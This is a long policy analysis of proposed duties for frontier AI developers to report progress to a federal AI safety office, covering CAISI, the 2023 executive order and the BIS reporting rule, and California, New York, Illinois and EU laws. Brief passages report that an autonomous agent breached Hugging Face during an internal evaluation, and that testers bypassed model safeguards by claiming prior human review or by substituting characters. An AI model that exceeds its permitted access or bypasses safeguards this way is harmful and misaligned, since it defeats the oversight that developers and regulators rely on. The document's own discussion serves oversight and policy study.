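# Annual progress reports from companies developing artificial general intelligence to a federal AI safety institute

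## What the duty would be and which agency would receive the reports

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. One way to govern that work would be to require each company to tell a federal body, at least once a year, how far its systems have advanced, what it expects next and how it manages the risks. The obvious recipient is a small office in the US Commerce Department that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. There is no agreed test for AGI, so it is open to dispute which companies would have to report.

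No federal law imposes such a duty. In the first week of December 2026, bills and drafts were still circulating in Congress with no consensus on their core ideas, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* found that the federal proposals had not yet become law, though several states had already legislated. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but a Republican president stays in office, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any statute uncertain.

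Meanwhile, six technology companies have a voluntary accord, which they signed with President Trump in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, and that each will aim to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The published timetable does not provide for sending that review to a federal agency.

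### Four obligations that resemble it

A progress report differs from a safety framework, which is a company's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. A framework sets out what the company will do if a model reaches some level of danger, but even an excellent one could leave the government with no idea whether the company's newest system is a week or three years from that level. The transparency report (or system card) published with a new model is closer to a progress report, since it describes tests and their results, but it covers only that model and comes out only when the model is released.

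Incident reports are required only after an event. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. A duty of this sort can miss a lot if its definitions are narrow. Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it is doubtful that it would have covered the breach that prompted it.

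Testing lets government evaluators examine the model themselves, which gives them better evidence than a company's description. But each test covers one system at one moment, usually shortly before release. Evaluators would not learn from it that the company has handed a growing share of its research to AI systems, or that it plans to train a far larger model next spring.

Licensing goes further than reporting because it requires companies to get permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would make companies obtain approval before they release an advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a stricter proposal, though not yet as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to approve any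 AI company worth $1 billion or more, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Those certifications look much like progress reports, but progress reports alone would have weaker consequences, because a company with only a reporting duty can file alarming news and go on working.

### The five choices

A reporting duty has to specify who reports, what they report, how often, to whom, and who checks the reports. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), shows that the first four can be settled briefly. Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts would report the full range of their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish everything except confidential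 commercial information. Checking gets less attention. The summary mentions penalties for failing to report, but none for false reports.

Each choice is harder for AGI. An inspector can measure whether a site draws 50 megawatts, but whether a company is pursuing AGI depends partly on its intentions, and lawmakers have preferred to use other criteria. Most current laws and bills use the amount of computing. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to. The AI Kill Switch Act uses financial thresholds, one of over $100 million in training cost and another of at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system.

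The reports could cover a narrow or wide range of topics. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill about dangerous capabilities, which are only part of what "progress" would mean. A fuller report would also cover internal deployment (a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it) and AI research automation (the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems). The revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure on AI research automation, according to Politico's reporting, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

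More frequent reports would be more current but more work for companies, and proposals range from Jayapal's quarterly certifications to the data-centre bill's annual filing. Who else sees a report depends on which agency receives it, since an agency may publish it, keep it confidential or pass it to the intelligence services. The pending bills also differ on who would check on the companies. A bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside them, while the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

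### The office in the Commerce Department

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models and lead federal work on AI safety. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and changed its emphasis. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and resisting "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that works on measurement and standards rather than enforcement.

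By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change indicates little about its work, since Trump had directed agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" or "artificial superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that greatly exceeds people in general ability. Hashim and colleagues, writing about the pending bills in December, still call the office CAISI, which is less likely to mislead.

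CAISI is very small for this job. The think tank IFP puts its fiscal year 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and a share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute differ, apparently because they start from different totals. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses the $10 million figure and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the $15 million figure and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP, which is arguing for more money, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million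 a year to carry out the tasks assigned to it by the administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025. IFP's list of those tasks does not include reading compulsory company reports, so a reporting duty would add to that work.

Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the head of the parent institute would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring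 it prominence and money. Which of them is right could matter to a company deciding how frank to be in a confidential report.

CAISI has access to models by agreement. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already renegotiated theirs, bringing the total to five developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* sets out the terms of the May agreements. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities. By the time of those agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.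 Earlier testing with Anthropic showed that a user could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters, and the company patched the flaws.

All of this depends on companies' consent. No statute establishes CAISI or its tasks, and it cannot compel a company to hand over models or documents or to answer questions. Transformer points out that no one in government or industry is legally required to act on its findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million, but according to Transformer it would mostly let CAISI keep doing what it does now, with more security.

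### The June 2026 order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which provides for government access to developers' models but not for reports. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order also invites them to discuss whether models still under development will meet the threshold. These discussions are its closest equivalent to progress reports.

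CAISI is not one of those three agencies, although it has a role in the resulting framework. The White House finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September, so it is hard for outsiders to know what it contains. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

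That clause did not stop the government from taking models off the market that month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts how Commerce imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos and Fable models. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July. Commerce, which houses CAISI, made the formal decision, but Transformer describes the outcome as the product of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but the evaluations appear to have had little influence. Part of this account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is roughly right, a shortage of technical information was not the government's problem in June. An annual report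 would have gone to the same office and might have had as little influence.

### The case for and the case against

The best reason to want reports is that the government cannot see models that companies use only internally. IFP argues that competition keeps much of what companies know secret, and that the briefings policymakers do get are infrequent and sanitized. The government would learn about a model late if it waited for release. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 or more specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can easily prove every copy has been deleted. He is especially worried about models that automate AI research, which companies have a strong incentive to use in-house first. He proposes monitoring chips, so his argument supports early knowledge in general more than annual reports in particular. Some in the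 industry accept the premise. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

But writing the reports would take up the time of the people who test models, and CAISI would have to hire others who could understand them. A candid report would also describe unreleased capabilities, research plans and known weaknesses, which a rival or a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, while a report vague enough to be safe to store would not be worth reading. Another objection is the fear that reporting would lead to licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes even the June order as voluntary in form but substantial in the institutions it builds, and Skadden's *New AI Executive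 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could become a foundation for heavier federal oversight. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness. The fear is reasonable, since all three of the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would give the government power to block dangerous models. But the sponsors of those bills proposed that power outright, without waiting for a reporting law to lead up to it.

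## The 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule

The federal government has come close to requiring progress reports once. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report regularly on their most powerful models. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* noted that the order was unusual because it put duties on private companies as well as on officials and agencies, which executive orders typically direct. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule never took effect, but its text is detailed enough to show what a company would have had to disclose and when.

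### What the order covered

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses, and the definition did not consider how close the company was to AGI.

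These companies had to tell the government about:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against tampering and intrusion;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous capabilities, and what the company had done in response.

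Under a separate requirement, any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. This left a large gap, since a company that had not run a test had no result to report. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, criticizes the whole scheme for never requiring companies to perform specific evaluations or report that particular capabilities had emerged.

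A definition based on capabilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order added provisional computing thresholds, which Commerce was to revise. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster was covered if it sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

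The 10^26 figure is still in use, although the order is no longer in force. In 2023 it reportedly exceeded the training computation of every model in use. According to an analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed it by May 2025. In practice the order applied to models that companies had not yet trained, so the duty to report plans was its most important part.

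### The quarterly schedule

BIS kept the 10^26 threshold in the proposal it published in the Federal Register (2024), and said it would cover biological models in a separate survey. It changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data centre. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, because a company that counted it as one could halve its reported total.

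Companies would have reported in two steps. By the 15th of January, April, July and October each year, a company would email BIS a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. The questions would have to cover the subjects listed in the executive order but could go further. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

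If a company plans well ahead, this schedule gives the government between three and six months' notice of a training run. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 July would not have to report it until 15 July, two weeks after the run began. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that such cases should be rare, since the largest runs take months and a company can manage only one or two a year. Previously, he writes, governments learned of new models when a company announced them or chose to tell officials beforehand.

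Belfield would like notice requirements to lead to stronger rules. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each large training run, and eventually approve runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches. Anyone who fears that reporting leads to licensing could cite his paper as evidence, but the BIS proposal gave the agency no power to delay or stop a run. A later government would have needed another rule, and quite possibly a new law, to add that power.

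When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected reporting to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. For five, it would be 1,000 hours each, which is still very little for a business that can afford a training run of this size. BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours, and the figure leaves out the time officials would spend reading the answers. Even if the figure is several times too low, the burden on companies is a weak objection to this particular design.

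### Why the order relied on a law from 1950

Congress had not given any agency broad power to regulate AI, so Biden needed an existing law to compel companies to report. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of the industrial base's capabilities. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to Commerce, and BIS already used it to survey industries.

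The main objection is that the order's purpose did not match the law's. A paper from the Mercatus Center attributes the order to worries about broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, but notes that its testing and reporting requirements draw on a Cold War defence statute. BIS replied that section 4.2 served defence even if much of the order did not. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies were building advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military products. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security.

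That is a good argument for asking about reliability and theft, but it is more strained for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. BIS argued that such results would show whether the defence industry needed new investment, or whether developers needed better safeguards against misuse, though checking safeguards looks a lot like safety regulation.

Another objection is that the rule would replace occasional surveys with permanent reporting. Skadden (2024) described the proposal as an amendment to BIS's survey regulations that would mandate "ongoing periodic reporting". BIS answered that AI was changing too fast for a single survey to stay accurate, and the Act mentions requiring reports and records without limiting how often. Supporters could also point out that presidents of both parties have relied on the Act. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to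 share safety data* (2023) cites Trump's use of it when COVID-19 struck, to restrict medical exports and increase production of essential supplies. But production and exports are closer to the core of a defence production law than safety test results are, so the precedent helps only a little. The order's revocation left the dispute unsettled.

Using the Act also made the reports secret. Section 705 forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This protected trade secrets but prevented outsiders from checking the reports against what they knew, and BIS did not propose to do much checking itself. The Act would have allowed inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposal relied on written questions. If a company's answers were incomplete, BIS would send them back.

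### What companies actually filed

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford the same day that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act in this way. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that Commerce had used the Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

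The survey is the only compulsory collection that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described when it proposed its rule eight months after the fact sheet, though the fact sheet had suggested a continuing system. The BIS press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a "pilot survey". There appears to be no public count of the companies that replied or account of their answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything new from the survey.

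Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed Commerce to write the rule. The revocation ended the reporting requirements, and his administration ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the order. Commerce does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposed rule, but no company was ever required to file a quarterly report.

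The revocation did not in itself remove BIS's survey power, which came from the older delegation. A later president might be able to restart the reports without Congress, and the next one could cancel them just as quickly. Trump has not restarted them, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that his voluntary June 2026 order shares some tasks with Biden's.

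### A training run in 2026 under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect as BIS proposed it, and a company planned to start a training run of 10^27 operations on 1 September 2026. That size is plausible. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations and thinks 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. Steady growth between those points would reach about 10^27 in 2026. The company would use a new cluster, ready in June, with a theoretical maximum of 3 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that maximum, the run would take about 96 days and finish in early December.

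The company would first report the cluster in the notice due on 15 January 2026, which covers plans up to 15 July. It would report the training run in the 15 April notice, four and a half months before the run started. BIS would then send its questions, and the company would have 30 days to describe the planned training, its security, and who would own and hold the weights. It would have no red-team results for the new model, which would not exist yet. The company would update its answers in the July and October notices.

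BIS would have early warning of the run's size but would get the test results much later. After the run ended in December, the next notice would be due on 15 January 2027. If BIS sent its questions that same day, the company would have until mid-February to answer. It would therefore have about ten weeks to use the finished model for its own work, or release it, before it had to report the test results. The delay could be longer, because the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

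Even complete and honest answers could leave out most of what would show progress towards AGI. Suppose the company found in December that the new model could do in an afternoon what took its engineers a week. This would matter for AI research automation, but the company could argue that it did not belong among the red-team results because it was not a flaw, a vulnerability or one of the order's four test subjects. The company could say the same about scores on general reasoning tests, the share of research it had handed to AI systems, and its estimate of when it would reach AGI. BIS could have asked about all of these, since its questions could cover any activity or risk of concern to national security, but unless it asked, the company had no clear duty to report them.

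Some commenters on the proposal saw the gap. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted BIS to require companies to give their best estimates of when they or others would develop models with certain security-relevant capabilities. It also proposed interviews with employees about the progress they expected, and a summary that non-experts could follow. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel through which individual staff and third parties could report.

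Palisade argued that forecasts would help the defence establishment prepare for future systems, which is the purpose of the Defense Production Act. The legal basis therefore does not explain why BIS left them out of its proposal. Forecasts would have been less reliable than a count of operations, and companies might have skewed them, but the government would have learned what the companies expected to build next.

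## Reports already required by California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

After the federal reporting plan ended in January 2025, California and the European Union went ahead with their own reporting requirements, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's. All four require companies to give a government body some information about their models, though none requires a company to report how close it is to AGI. These requirements are the best evidence of how a federal progress report might work.

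### California's framework and quarterly summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could therefore pursue AGI and only have to disclose some basic facts about any model it released and report serious incidents.

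The law centers on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A sudden jump in a model's general ability is not a catastrophic risk in itself, even if it brings the company much closer to AGI.

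Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, which makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding but gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

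A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a report on it.

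California's separate duty for those models is probably the closest American law comes to requiring a progress report. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Companies submit these summaries confidentially, and the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so the Office does not have to release them on request.

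Several details weaken the quarterly internal-use summaries. A company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one if it tells the Office in writing. It has to summarise "any assessment", so it has nothing to send if it has made none, much like the red-team results under Biden's order. (Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, though, and ignoring the framework would be a violation.) The Office has an explicit duty to review incident reports but not these summaries. It may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries. The annual report that the Office must write for the Legislature also covers only incidents, so a handful of emergency officials may be the only people outside the company who ever read the summaries.

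Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to choose their own definition. The definition matters because an engineer may notice something odd in the logs weeks before anyone understands what the model did.

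Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and much less for the leading developers. The law penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees are the most likely to expose a false statement, but the law's special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who knew a summary was wrong might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

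### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. A company can therefore prepare one set of documents for both states.

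The most useful difference is that New York requires developers to register. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the required contents as the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. Developers also pay a share of the department's costs. The statement doesn't cover the models themselves, but registration gives officials a list of who should be reporting, and the payments help fund the staff who read the reports. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to identify for itself which companies to survey in 2024, and CAISI depends on a small federal budget.

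New York also requires companies to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it. The office will share enforcement with the attorney general. Its rulemaking power could be important, because it may be able to clarify what a report should contain without new legislation. New York's act, however, has no whistleblower provisions.

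Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its own framework. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that the act sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public gets a redacted version.

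This is an annual report to a government, written by someone other than the company, which is more than the Commerce Department ever proposed. But the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, and a company whose models had become twice as capable since the last audit would not necessarily have to mention it. A federal law could widen the audit, for example by having the auditor also check the company's figures on its own use of AI in research.

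SB 315 also requires an annual disclosure statement, starting in January 2027, but it covers only corporate identity, ownership, contacts and fees. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, but secondary accounts disagree on whether that duty begins in January 2027 (Carahsoft) or January 2028 (National Law Review). Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts it as an improvement on California.

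Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around written, published safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could override the state laws. Short of that, California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. California's clause applies only to incidents, so a new federal progress report would not automatically excuse a company from the state's quarterly summaries, even if the two contained much the same information.

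### The European model report

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 is right, that model would exceed the European threshold but not California's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission can therefore learn of a large training run before it finishes, which was also the purpose of the quarterly notices that BIS proposed.

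The details of reporting are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the European market. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the work behind the report to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless simpler methods can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

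Measure 7.1 of the code requires the report to describe the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other models. The report must also cover how the company has used the model and expects to use it, expressly including use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Companies must therefore report on AI research automation, which comes up under the American state laws only if a company treats it as a source of catastrophic risk.

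Measure 7.5 of the code comes closer still to requiring reports on progress. It covers developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as newly found scaling laws (regularities in how performance improves with more data or computing) that suggest new ways to make models more capable, or new architectures that are materially more efficient. A company must also report if its model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, since that would make the model harder to monitor. This information would help a government judge how far away AGI is, and would also be very valuable to the company's rivals.

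The previous section imagined a company that finds in December 2026 that its new model can do in an afternoon what takes its engineers a week. Under SB 53, the company would tell California this only if it came up in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company had signed the European code and wanted to sell the model in Europe, it would have to describe the model's role in developing other models, whether or not it thought that role dangerous. But the Model Report is tied to the European market, so if the company kept the model in-house for six months to speed up its own research, the report would not be due until those months had passed, when the information might be most out of date.

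After release, a signatory must update the report if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months, twice as often as an annual progress report. It can skip an update in some cases, for instance if it is about to release a more capable model.

The Commission had no enforcement powers in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. When it demands information, it must state the purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million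 per violation in California.

The power to ask follow-up questions may matter more than the fines. A careless reader would accept a Model Report that mentions in one sentence that the company "uses the model to assist research staff." An official who can ask what share of experiments the model designed, and get a binding answer by a fixed date, is much more likely to find out what that sentence means. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

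### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a duty to publish can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, following the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' advertising. They are much stricter when a law requires a business to express an opinion on a disputed subject.

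SB 53 requires developers to publish both uncontroversial facts and contested judgements. Nobody could seriously object to publishing a model's release date. But large developers must also publish a summary of their assessment of whether the model could help someone kill more than 50 people, and some people in the industry think such fears are exaggerated. California could reply that the law lets each company decide what its framework contains and what conclusions it reaches.

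Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suggest how a court might approach this. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a state law that made large social media companies report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general would publish the reports. The court found that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take public positions on controversial subjects.

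*NetChoice v. Bonta* suggests that keeping reports confidential may not protect a reporting requirement from a First Amendment challenge. California had required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The state could demand these assessments but had to keep them confidential, and it argued that this took them outside the First Amendment. The court disagreed, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision against California's collection of charities' donor lists, which the state was also supposed to keep private.

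Neither law was about AI, and both required companies to judge what other people say online. Asking a company how it guards its model weights is very different, so a court could distinguish SB 53 from both cases, though it is hard to be confident about the parts that call for opinions.

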